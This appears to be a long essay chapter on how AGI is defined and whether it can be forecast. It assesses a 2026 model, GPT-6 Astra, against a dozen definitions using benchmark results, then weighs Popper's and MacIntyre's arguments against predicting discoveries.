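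Optimisation means finding the best option among many. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint state that all optimisation methods perform equally well on average over a set of problems exactly when every problem is equally likely and the set is closed under shuffling. A set is closed under shuffling if, for each problem, it also contains every version with the same values reassigned to different inputs. Shuffling the heights on a map would scatter mountain peaks among points at sea level, and a collection of real landscapes would contain almost none of the shuffled maps. Igel and Toussaint report that the kinds of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy the condition.

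A learner that prefers simple rules also needs representative examples to learn broadly. In another of Lattimore and Hutter's cases, the right label for a four-digit binary number is its first digit. A learner that sees only the eight numbers beginning with 0 will probably settle on the simplest rule that fits, "always 0", and get the other eight wrong. Broad learning is possible in a world with patterns, but this mathematics does not show that current systems have achieved it.

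There is still a practical case for specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues expect a system that only folds proteins to do so better than a system with the same resources that also folds laundry. This is plausible, but they allow an exception for general systems with specialised parts, and some models already use only a subset of their parameters for each query. A general system can also use a specialist as a tool, as a language model does when it runs a chess engine. A system could also be general without being the best at folding proteins.

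### General relative to which tasks

Even if humans count as general, a claim that some machine is an AGI may leave out too much to be true or false. Angshul Majumdar, in *The Relativity of AGI*, treats AGI as a relation between a system and four other things, written AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B). A is the system and T is a family of tasks. The distribution μ gives each task's share of the total, Π scores performance, and B is the budget of computing power, memory, examples, time and tools. The system must meet nine conditions, which include adapting to new tasks and judging its own chances of success accurately. To meet the condition for breadth, it must reach a score of θ on nearly all tasks drawn from μ:

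P(score ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is the failure rate that the definition tolerates.

Majumdar proves that the verdict depends on μ. Suppose a system does well on one task and badly on another, and the pass mark lies between the two scores. The system passes if μ contains only the first task and fails if μ contains only the second. Smaller changes to μ can also reverse the verdict. Suppose the definition tolerates 5% failures and the system fails 3% of the time. If an evaluator replaces 6% of the tasks with one that the system always fails, its failure rate rises to about 9%. Majumdar describes the changes needed as arbitrarily small, but the proof covers only changes larger than δ, and a system that passes comfortably would still pass after a small enough change. Majumdar concludes that a date for AGI has no formal meaning unless the forecaster specifies the tasks and how to score them.

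*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight senses in which machine learning researchers use "generality". These include the variety of tasks a system can do, whether developers could train it for any task, whether it can cope with data unlike its training data, whether it can handle different types of data, and whether it performs in ways that surprise people. A system can be general in one of these senses and not in others.

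But a claim that depends on a choice of tasks can still have a definite meaning. Speed is relative too, yet a driver who reports doing 60 does not need to add "relative to the road". Forecasters can similarly specify the tasks. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, one threshold they commonly use is AI that could automate more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025. Nobody would test generality on a distribution with only one task, like those in Majumdar's proof. It matters more whether the verdict changes between distributions that people might reasonably choose. It often will for jagged systems, so Majumdar is right to ask for the details, but it would not change for a system that did well on all those distributions.

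Majumdar also uses Rice's theorem, a standard result in computer science, to argue that no program could examine the code of any system and always determine correctly whether it is an AGI. The theorem applies to almost every question about what programs do, including whether a program ever prints a wrong sum, but people still learn a lot by testing particular programs.

### Contested words and vague words

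Specifying the tasks will not end the argument if people disagree about which tasks should count. Gallie's idea of an essentially contested concept is meant for such disagreements. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones finds that "intelligence" both praises and describes, and that it has several of the features Gallie described. The word covers several qualities at once, new cases can change its use, and people who use it one way know that others dispute that use. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether it meets a further condition, that all sides accept some shared example. Human beings are the obvious candidate, but LeCun rejects that example.

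Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that other researchers have described privacy and fairness as contested in this way. Fairness even has several mutually incompatible mathematical definitions. They want AI researchers to treat the disagreement over AGI as a sign of conflicting values, and they do not think contested topics are a problem in themselves.

A term can be contested without being incoherent. "Round square" is incoherent because nothing could satisfy it. "Adult" is only vague. Nobody can identify the day on which a child becomes an adult, but a six-year-old clearly isn't one and a forty-year-old clearly is. AGI also has clear cases. A pocket calculator is not an AGI, while a machine that could learn any job as fast as the best people, and then do it as well as they do, would meet the definitions given by both OpenAI's charter and the ARC Prize Foundation.

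The comparison with "adult" is imperfect, because age is a single scale and everyone can agree which of two children is nearer to adulthood. Jagged systems vary on many scales, so people can disagree about which of two models is nearer to AGI. The range of borderline cases may also be so wide that AI systems could spend years in it. Aguilera Briones notes that a shared vocabulary can be vaguer than a rule for deciding whether AGI has arrived. A forecaster could allow for this vagueness by giving two dates, one for the first system to meet any serious definition and one for the first to meet them all.

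### Whether any threshold matters

In *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nothing in particular would follow if a system met some definition of AGI. They wrote it when some commentators were calling OpenAI's new model o3 a kind of AGI. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, the goal of the Manhattan Project. An explosion left no doubt that the project had succeeded, and the bomb soon changed world politics. If AGI were that kind of milestone, they argue, it should be obvious when someone had built it.

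Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on a distinction between capability, which is the set of tasks a system can solve, and power, which is what its surroundings allow it to change. Even a very capable system could not do a medical researcher's job unless people let it run large experiments on patients, which Narayanan and Kapoor think people should not allow. Whether a system meets an economic definition of AGI, such as OpenAI's, therefore depends on the world as well as the system, and nobody could test it in a laboratory. Definitions based on a system's inner workings are also hard to test, and definitions based on benchmarks encourage developers to aim for the score. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, whether or not anyone calls it AGI.

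Some supporters of the term agree that the human level has no special importance. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told Musser. His reason was that he and the other pioneers expected machines to go past it.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that researchers should not make AGI their goal, which is a separate question from whether anyone can build it. They think the shared term makes people seem to agree when they don't, and that vague aims lead to experiments that nobody can refute. Aiming for generality also lets researchers put off deciding what a tool is for, and commercial incentives can favour goals with little scientific or social merit. They admit that better definitions might solve these problems, but think "AGI" is now so closely associated with hype that careful definitions would not be enough. They would rather see researchers pursue many specific goals.

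The case against a single threshold is strong, but a gradual change can still be large and fast. Power also depends partly on capability, since people have more reason to hand control to a system that does the work well. And recursive self-improvement may be one threshold that matters. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it would speed up progress without limit, but they accept that they could be wrong and that it might have some sudden effects, so they want early warning systems for it. They point out that definitions of AGI do not test for it. AI might automate AI research while remaining bad at much else, or it might match people across most tasks without speeding up research very much.

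### Forecasting abilities by name

Forecasters can avoid these problems by dropping the term "AGI" and forecasting particular abilities. They could ask when AI will finish a month-long software project without help, learn an unfamiliar game as quickly as a person, or take an AI research project from question to result. Each question needs its own test and can have its own date. Amodei's description of "powerful AI" partly does this by including abilities such as proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and writing difficult software from scratch, so people can see whether AI gains one ability before another.

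The drawback is that developers can target any ability on a published list, as they can with a benchmark. A list also leaves out tasks nobody thought of, and handling those is a large part of what people mean by "general". The broad term is still useful for discussing whether a system could handle such tasks, as long as people don't mistake it for a measurement. For most questions about jobs, security or research, the named abilities are more informative.

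### Why a confused word would not make AI distant

Dropping the term "AGI" would not change how fast AI systems improve. LeCun hates the term, but he said so in a talk about how AI will match and exceed human-level intelligence. The paper he co-wrote proposes building AI that can learn to beat humans at any task humans can do.

LeCun does call predictions of AGI within a year or two "completely delusional", but for reasons that have little to do with the word. He thinks that predicting tokens is the wrong way to learn about the physical world. He also argues that a language model's errors build up as its output gets longer. If the chance of an error at each step is e, the chance of getting through n steps without one is:

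(1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1% per step, the formula gives about a 37% chance of success over 100 steps and less than 1% over 500. It assumes that errors are independent and that the system never corrects one, but an agent that runs its own code can often find and fix its mistakes. Whether it corrects enough of them is an engineering question that does not depend on the definition of AGI.

Some people who accept the concept are also cautious about timing. According to Fortune (2026), Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and both he and LeCun doubted that language models would lead to human-level intelligence. A month earlier, Hassabis's colleague Shane Legg had said that a "minimal AGI", able to handle many human cognitive tasks, could arrive as early as 2028.

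## Whether AGI has already arrived: GPT-6 Astra judged by each definition

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, seven months after Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Outsiders measured Astra soon after its release and still disagreed about what to call it, which makes it a good test of whether the definitions agree.

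### The claims and the replies

Brockman's claim was weaker than the headlines suggested. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) quotes him as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there". But according to Huxiu, when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was now more of a mission or spiritual concept. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but no such moment had come. He thought Astra, its predecessor or its successor might be the model that crosses most people's threshold for AGI.

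The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Huang posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September and promised 400,000 more of Nvidia's AI chips. In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him how soon an AI could start a technology company and build it up to a value of $1 billion. Huang answered that we already had AGI, and added that the company wouldn't have to stay that valuable. Fortune (2026) notes that few AI researchers accept that definition. Nvidia also makes money when people believe that its chips lead to AGI, so Huang's claim is weak evidence by itself.

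Gary Marcus answered that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Still, in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found the model impressive and felt vindicated that it used explicit symbols to model unfamiliar games, an approach he had promoted for nearly a decade. But he thought nobody yet knew how robust this ability was, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

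In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), two Australian academics gave different reasons for doubting the claim that Astra is AGI. Toby Walsh said he was sure an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson said there was no stable definition to judge Astra against. Testing could prove Walsh wrong, but Johnson's objection would apply to any model, however good.

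### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September the AGI Society, which has a conference and a journal on the subject, assessed Astra against tests that researchers have proposed. These include the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to originate something its designers cannot account for, and an employment test, which requires machines to do the jobs that people are paid to do. The society concluded that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". It relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, and noted that nobody had directly tested Astra on some other proposed abilities.

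OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page, gives most of the scores that the society used, along with results for OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and for Anthropic's Claude models:

| Test | What it asks for | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best Claude score listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Answers to research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Tasks done by operating a computer | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
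| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents using a computer | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| AutomationBench | Professional workflows | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answers to expert-level academic questions | 57.2% | not given | 65.0% |

The OSWorld figure includes partial credit for unfinished tasks and covers only tasks that work without an internet connection, so it doesn't mean that Astra finishes 73 tasks in 100. OpenAI's table also has no human scores, so it is hard to know whether 41.4% on AutomationBench is worse than a typical office worker would do. Most definitions of AGI depend on comparisons of that sort.

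If Astra's breadth makes it an AGI, then GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 are probably AGIs too. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) combines many tests into one index, on which Astra scored 61, the same as Sol and 5 points below Fable.

The society also pointed to a proof that OpenAI announced within days of the claims, which solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra put it into a form that a computer could check. The proof is strong evidence of what OpenAI can build, but Astra deserves credit only for that second step.

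### Why Astra has two ARC-AGI-3 scores

ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, does compare models with people. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects the model to the game.

A model plays each game through a long series of requests. With the standard harness, the only reasoning it carries from one request to the next is what it chooses to write down in notes. The other harness uses features OpenAI built for Astra, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense the conversation when it gets too long. The harness affected scores far more than the amount of reasoning the testers requested. Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting with OpenAI's features, and between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness. It apparently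 struggled with the standard harness mainly because it kept losing its earlier reasoning, since it could work out nearly all the games when that reasoning was preserved.

The lower figure compares Astra with other models under identical conditions, and the higher one measures what Astra can do with its maker's own memory features. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. The higher score is arguably the fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their reasoning between moves, but good software around a model can also hide the model's weaknesses. TechRepublic reports that Nvidia reached 100% by adding elaborate memory and tools to Claude Opus 5, which scores about 30% without them.

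The average human tester scored 48%, according to TechRepublic, so Astra did better than the average person in both set-ups. With OpenAI's features, it also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after models learned to finish the games, and it calls the result a major milestone. But ARC Prize does not claim Astra is an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations in life.

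### The case that AGI came earlier

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig think the first AGI appeared years before Astra. "We got AGI when we started to have language," Agüera y Arcas told Musser. He suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it gives a system a much broader range of abilities. Language is more separate from other abilities in people, since brain damage can destroy someone's ability to speak but leave them able to do mathematics, play chess and compose music. In language models, he argues, linguistic ability and reasoning aren't clearly separated, so there is no fixed list of things users can ask for. A model can also call on other programs for tasks it does badly.

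This explains well why one training task led to so many uses, but it doesn't establish that a model can do well what people can ask it to do. A system that attempts everything and fails at most of it is general only in a limited sense, and Google DeepMind's levels would rate it as "emerging", not "competent". Few people would dispute that language models are broad, so much of the disagreement with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig is about how well a system must perform.

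A 2026 comment in the journal Nature argued that AI already has human-level intelligence. According to *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, the philosopher Edward Feser replied that this argument relies on an inadequate definition of intelligence. Better test scores can't settle his objection, because the dispute is about whether such scores are evidence of intelligence.

### What may still be missing

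Joscha Bach, another early adopter of the term AGI, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet. The ARC result only partly addresses this objection. Astra learned new games in fewer moves than people did, but the benchmark counts only what happens during the game, not the training beforehand, which Chollet's formula would include. Evolution also prepared human brains for a world of objects and space, and nobody knows how to weigh that against a model's training text.

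Continual learning is a separate gap. People change as they work, while a model's parameters normally stay fixed after release. OpenAI's coding software lets Astra keep notes and search earlier stretches of a long job, and Brockman told Stratechery that it matters little whether memories are stored in the parameters or in a scratchpad, as long as the system adapts to its user's needs. That seems reasonable for a single project, but Huxiu's complaint is harder to answer. Astra invents a compact notation for each game, recording moves such as "extend8 to3", but then discards it, so what it works out does not accumulate across tasks.

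Critics also say that Astra lacks originality. Goertzel told Musser that it only does faster what he could do himself. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) recounts Hassabis's proposal to train a system on what people knew in 1910 and see whether it comes up with general relativity. Mike Knoop, co-founder of ARC Prize, sees invention as the major remaining gap.

Astra has nevertheless found new mathematics. It helped to show that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, down from the previous record of 240, and it improved part of a result on unusually large gaps between primes that had stood for more than 80 years. Mathematicians had already posed both problems, so this is better evidence that Astra can find original answers than that it can find original questions, though most people never do either.

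Reliability matters most for definitions based on work. Astra's time horizon is far shorter at 80% reliability than at 50%, which suggests that someone still has to check much of what it produces. The charter's definition, based on economically valuable work, is the natural standard for a claim by OpenAI's president. But TechRepublic noticed that OpenAI launched Astra without a score on GDPval, its own benchmark of such work, and EconoTimes (2026) reported that there was still none in late October. A high score would have strengthened Brockman's case without proving it, since doing sample tasks well is easier than holding down a job.

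### The Marcus-Brundage tasks

Marcus has a more demanding list. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks and bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of them by then. A panel of judges will decide. Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if AI falls short, and Marcus will give $2,000 if it doesn't. At those odds, Brundage's side is worth taking only if AI's chance of success is above 10/11, or about 91%.

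The tasks include writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel. A reader of Marcus and Brundage objected that very few people can do such things, so a machine that could would be closer to superintelligence. The objection is fair, because a test that nearly everyone would fail is a poor test of whether a machine has reached the human level. Forrester accuses critics of moving the goalposts, and says that Marcus first helped to write the definition based on ten mental abilities and then shifted to the ten tasks. The dates don't support this charge, because Marcus made the bet at the end of 2024 and the definition appeared in 2025.

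*On Progress Toward AGI* quotes Marcus as writing in September that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. This was his own view, not a ruling by the judges. He may already have been too strict about one task, converting mathematical proofs into a form that computers can check, since Astra did this for the Navier–Stokes proof. But the task requires a system that can do it for any proof in the literature.

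### The verdicts

The table shows whether Astra meets the main definitions and tests of AGI, based on the evidence available in autumn 2026. "Undecidable" means that the definition has no agreed pass mark or that nobody has the evidence to apply it.

| Definition or test | Evidence about GPT-6 Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Earlier GPT models could already converse like people | Met |
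| Open-ended ability through language (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Users can ask for almost anything, as they could in 2023 | Met |
| "Emerging AGI" on Google DeepMind's levels | Leading models had this rating in 2023 | Met |
| "Competent AGI" on the same levels | Strong in mathematics and recall, weak in learning from experience; the result depends on the list of tasks | Undecidable |
| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | Nobody can calculate the score, and it has no pass mark | Undecidable |
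| OpenAI's charter: outperforming humans at most valuable work | No GDPval score; 41.4% on AutomationBench, with no human comparison | Undecidable |
| OpenAI's other wording: "generally smarter than humans" | The wording leaves out which humans and which tasks | Undecidable |
| Hassabis's general relativity test | Astra's training text postdates the theory | Undecidable |
| ARC Prize: learning any skill a human can, as efficiently | 62.7% in the set-up that an AGI should master | Not met |
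| Hendrycks and colleagues: full marks on ten mental abilities | Full marks require lasting memory, for which Astra depends on notes | Not met |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | None, by Marcus's count | Not met |
| The coffee test, which Scientific American describes: making coffee in a stranger's home | Astra is software without a body | Not met |

The verdicts differ almost entirely because the definitions differ, not because of disagreement about what Astra did. Astra meets the definitions that require breadth or fluent conversation, and fails those that require the ability to do everything some person can do. Most of the definitions closest to how companies talk about AGI are undecidable because they don't specify a test. Some verdicts also depend on details. If ARC Prize accepted OpenAI's memory features as standard, its verdict on the same model would change from "not met"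 to "undecidable".

Three of the definitions in the table have been met, yet people still dispute whether AGI has arrived. Huxiu argues that the dispute itself proves it has not, since nobody would argue about a system that had really crossed the threshold. That would follow if AGI were a single event like the first atomic explosion, but if the term is vague, people can go on arguing long after some reasonable definitions have been met.

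The concept of AGI still has clear cases, but it is too coarse to classify today's systems. Depending on the definition, AGI may have arrived with the language models of 2023 or may still require a Nobel-worthy discovery. Brockman's guess that most people's threshold lies within one model of Astra looks too narrow.

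## The view that the timing and nature of AGI cannot be forecast

Under the stricter definitions, AGI has not arrived, and some people think nobody can know when it will arrive or what it will be like. Few of them call AGI impossible. They argue that forecasting AGI means forecasting discoveries, and that nobody can say what a discovery will be before making it. The argument comes from the philosopher of science Karl Popper, who used it against Marxism.

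### Popper's argument

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked the belief that history follows laws from which people can work out its next stages. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about the book, quotes the five steps of his argument from the preface. In slightly simpler words, they are:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
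2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So no scientific theory of history can serve as a basis for predicting it.
5. So historicists are attempting something impossible.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Popper defended it briefly by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had known what the internet would be and how it would work, that knowledge would already have existed in 1957. Popper admitted that this was not a proof. He published one later, in *The Open Universe* (1982), which tries to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. Roughly, a machine that could print next year's result today would already have reached it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's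 *Karl Popper*, he extended this argument to whole societies, concluding that they cannot predict their own future knowledge.

Popper also separated conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will happen", from prophecies, which say that Y will happen without any condition. Astronomers can say when the next eclipse will come only because the solar system is isolated and repeats the same motions, and human society is neither isolated nor repetitive in this way. "AGI will arrive by 2030" is a prophecy in Popper's sense. "If developers train a model with ten times the computing power, its pretraining loss will fall by about this much" is a conditional prediction, a kind that Popper accepted.

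He also said, as quoted by Naimisha Forest, that the argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences them. It does not refute every kind of social prediction, and economists can still test theories by predicting what will happen under certain conditions. People who borrow the argument tend to leave out this limit.

### MacIntyre's wheel and Deutsch's prophecies

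In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre retold an illustration of Popper's in which someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that the wheel will be invented within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The first person struggles to describe a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle, then realises that nobody will invent the wheel now, because describing it has amounted to inventing it. To predict an invention, you have to say what it is, and in the case of the wheel that is enough to invent it.

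MacIntyre confined this claim to radically new concepts. He expected readers to object that Jules Verne, and long before him the inventor of the Icarus myth, had predicted flying machines. He replied that anyone who knows what a bird is and what a machine is can combine the two, so the idea of a flying machine was new but not radically new. He also counted only predictions with rational grounds, which excludes fortune-tellers' lucky guesses.

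MacIntyre's second argument, from mathematics, is weaker. It concerns a hypothetical program that could pick out some unproved statements that mathematicians will prove within ten years. MacIntyre concluded that no such program could exist, because the logician Alonzo Church had shown that no procedure can decide, for every statement in a system rich enough for arithmetic, whether it has a proof. But Church's result does not rule out this program, which would only have to get some statements right.

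*After Virtue, 3rd edition*, Dallas Baptist University's outline of MacIntyre's book, lists three sources of unpredictability besides new concepts: decisions that people have not made yet; the game-like character of social life, in which people act on imperfect knowledge and exploit it; and pure accident. All three would affect the date of AGI even if it needed no new ideas. AI companies have not decided what they will spend on training in 2030, they hide results from one another, and a war could cut off their supply of chips. MacIntyre still counted scheduled behaviour, statistical regularities and the ordinary workings of nature among the things people can predict.

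The physicist David Deutsch drew a similar distinction in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) between prediction, which follows from a good explanation of how something works, and prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can know yet. In a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon, he was sure that AGI was possible because a universal computer can simulate any physical process, including the workings of a brain. But he thought that nobody understood how people create new explanations, that programmers could not write a program for something they didn't understand, and that faster computers would not help. He thought the field needed a breakthrough in philosophy, and wrote that a single idea might be enough, although it would have to be one of the best ideas ever.

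On Deutsch's view, AGI could be near, since someone could have the necessary idea next week, but training ever larger models won't produce it. Language models provide some evidence against the second claim, because they have found new mathematics without anyone first working out a philosophical theory of creativity. Someone who shares Deutsch's view could reply that a proof of a statement other people had already formulated is not a new explanation. That reply is reasonable for now, but it will become harder to defend if models start to propose theories that scientists find worth testing.

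### The missing theory and radical uncertainty

Evans reaches a similar conclusion without Popper's logic. He argues that nobody has a coherent theory of what general intelligence is or why people seem to have more of it than dogs, and that nobody knows why language models work so well or how much they can improve. Evans grants that observation can come before theory, as Galileo came before Newton, but he argues that people cannot plot themselves and ChatGPT on one chart and draw a line to where they meet. In his view, averaging expert opinions doesn't help, any more than a well-designed survey of theologians would establish the nature of God, because the experts could all be wrong.

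The lack of a theory also means that nobody knows what kind of thing AGI would be. It might be a hundred times more intelligent than a person, or only faster. Evans even considers a very useful general intelligence no cleverer than a dog, which has general intelligence of a kind and a superhuman sense of smell. The sceptics have a good record on this question. Gubrud made the same point in 1997, and today's models, with their uneven abilities, look little like anyone's picture of an artificial person.

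The May 2024 remark about the chart has held up less well, because time horizons and ARC-AGI-3 now put people and models on a common scale, at least for particular kinds of task. But nobody knows where on that scale AGI begins.

Some sceptics in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, go further and call the uncertainty irreducible. They regard a stated probability of AGI by a certain year as a gut feeling expressed as a number, and some of them give such numbers only because the debate seems to demand it. One of them compares the problem to predicting whether and when the universe might suddenly end. Physicists would need to know which theory of physics is right, and string theory alone allows an astronomical number of versions. This sceptic argues that theories of the mind are in a similar state, so the time spent on forecasts would be better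 spent on the science.

That is sensible advice about how to spend one's time, but AGI forecasts can still be informative, because a probability can summarize weak evidence. Someone planning a career or a power station would have reason to choose differently if the chance of AGI by 2030 were about 80% rather than about 20%, and they have to choose even if they refuse to give a number.

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) focuses more on what AI will do than on when it will arrive. He argues that nobody today can foresee AI's longer-term effects, just as nobody at the beginning of the printing press or of fossil fuels had much idea of the changes they would bring. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about predictions that AGI will destroy humanity, treating every specific scenario as fairly unlikely. He adds that destruction is easier to describe than a future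 in which everything fits together, so people who keep arguing about the future become more pessimistic.

In the same essay, Cowen does predict that AI will be transformational and that its benefits will considerably outweigh its harms. He also accepts that people can predict the short-term effects of a new technology, though imperfectly. That exception matters for the dispute about AGI because many of the people he disagrees with are making claims about the next few years.

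### What the argument leaves open

The logical part of Popper's case proves less than it seems to. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever people will know later and do not know now, then nobody knows any of it now. The article compares this to a professor telling a class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Similarly, Popper's logic cannot show that there are discoveries still to come. The article accepts that there almost certainly are, but only as an inference from past experience. Someone who invokes Popper about AGI therefore still needs separate evidence that AGI requires a discovery nobody has made yet.

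People can know something about a future discovery without knowing its content. The article notes that some people predicted television early in the 20th century, although they had no idea how to make a television set. The wheel is unusual because a description of one is almost a set of instructions for making it. AGI is much more like television, since Gubrud could describe what it would do without being able to build it. People can also estimate the number of future discoveries without knowing what they will be. A patent office, for example, can estimate how many applications it will receive next year without being able to describe any of the inventions.

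Moore's law is the best-known case of people forecasting a capability without knowing the inventions it would require. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year. He predicted that this would continue for a decade, taking the number from about 60 to about 65,000. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years. Starting from N₀ components, the number after t years is then:

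N = N₀ × 2^(t/2)

Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Doubling that every two years gives about 77 billion by 2021. The largest laptop chip that Apple released that year had 57 billion, so the formula was off by less than one doubling. Along the way, engineers had to develop fin-shaped transistors and machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, but Moore's forecast didn't depend on his knowing about either.

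Popper's reply to this kind of example was that a trend, unlike a law of nature, lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts his point, a trend therefore cannot be the basis for a prediction. Processor clock speeds, for example, also rose for decades, but they levelled off around 2005 because faster chips ran too hot. Someone who extended the curves for transistor counts and clock speeds in 2000 would have been right about transistors and badly wrong about speed, and could not have told from the curves alone which one would continue. Moore's law may also have lasted partly because chip companies believed in it and planned their investments around it.

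This is a good reason for wide margins of error, but not for giving up on forecasting. MacIntyre himself supplies some evidence for using trends. To embarrass economists, he cited a finding that growth forecasts based on their most sophisticated theories did worse than assuming the average growth of the previous ten years. The finding also means that people without a good theory can sometimes forecast better than people who think they have one. So the lack of a theory of general intelligence, which Evans stresses, does not by itself make a trend useless.

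As a precedent, Moore's law supports forecasts of some things about AI more than others. The article in which Moore predicted the growth in transistor counts also correctly foresaw home computers and portable communication devices, but his formula gave no date for either. Pretraining loss and time horizons are like transistor counts in that people can measure them and extend the curve. AGI is more like the home computer, with the added difficulty that people disagree about what would count as AGI. A forecast that models will complete month-long software tasks by a certain date is therefore better supported than a forecast of AGI by that date, even if both are based on the same curve.

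### Whether AGI still needs a new idea

Popper's argument applies in full if AGI needs an idea that nobody has had. But if AGI needs only more of what developers already do, such as larger models, more reinforcement learning and better software for memory, its date would depend mainly on money, chips, electricity and how long current scaling trends continue. These are hard to forecast, but forecasting them doesn't require predicting new ideas. One of the effective altruist sceptics makes the same distinction, accepting that people who think AGI is a matter of scaling language models can try to plot the scaling on a graph and look for the threshold.

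MacIntyre's distinction between new and radically new concepts matters here because much recent progress has come from combining familiar ones. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, combine language models with reinforcement learning, and both existed long before. By MacIntyre's standard, people could in principle have predicted that combination. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 are another example, since the gap between them came from memory software rather than a new idea.

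There is also evidence for the other side. Models still do not keep learning after release as people do, and notes may not be an adequate substitute. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, said in a 2025 interview that the field was back in an "age of research". He estimated that AI that learns as people do and then surpasses them was five to twenty years away. Asked how such learning might work, he said that he had many opinions but that this was one of the ideas people in machine learning don't discuss freely. Outsiders therefore can't check his forecast, and a Popperian would ask how anyone can date research that has yet to be done.

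One possible answer is to treat the discovery as a random event. If the chance of finding the missing idea is the same every year, and the average wait is w years, the chance of finding it within t years is:

P = 1 − e^(−t/w)

If the average wait for a discovery is 10 years, the chance of one within the next 10 years is 63%, and if the average wait is 50 years, the chance is still 18%. The formula can be used without describing the idea to be discovered, so it avoids the paradox of the wheel. But nobody knows the average wait, and past breakthroughs in AI are too few and too different from one another to provide an estimate. MacIntyre accepted that people can explain how often certain types of discovery occur in a given period. This is somewhat encouraging, but explaining a rate afterwards is easier than predicting it.

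A forecaster also has to allow for not knowing whether known methods are enough to produce AGI. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2035 if they are and a 10% chance if they are not. Someone who thinks it 80% likely that known methods are enough should put the overall chance at 66%, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66. Someone who thinks it only 20% likely should put it at 24%. These two people could agree about every graph and still give very different forecasts. Nobody can be certain beforehand that known methods will be enough, and this seems to me the most defensible part of the case against precise dates.

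Even if AGI requires a new idea, the wait may not be long. OpenAI published its first GPT model in 2018, when few people took the approach seriously as a path to AGI. Seven years later, language models were solving new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Nobody knew how to achieve this in 2018, but a forecaster who ruled it out by 2025 for that reason would have been wrong.

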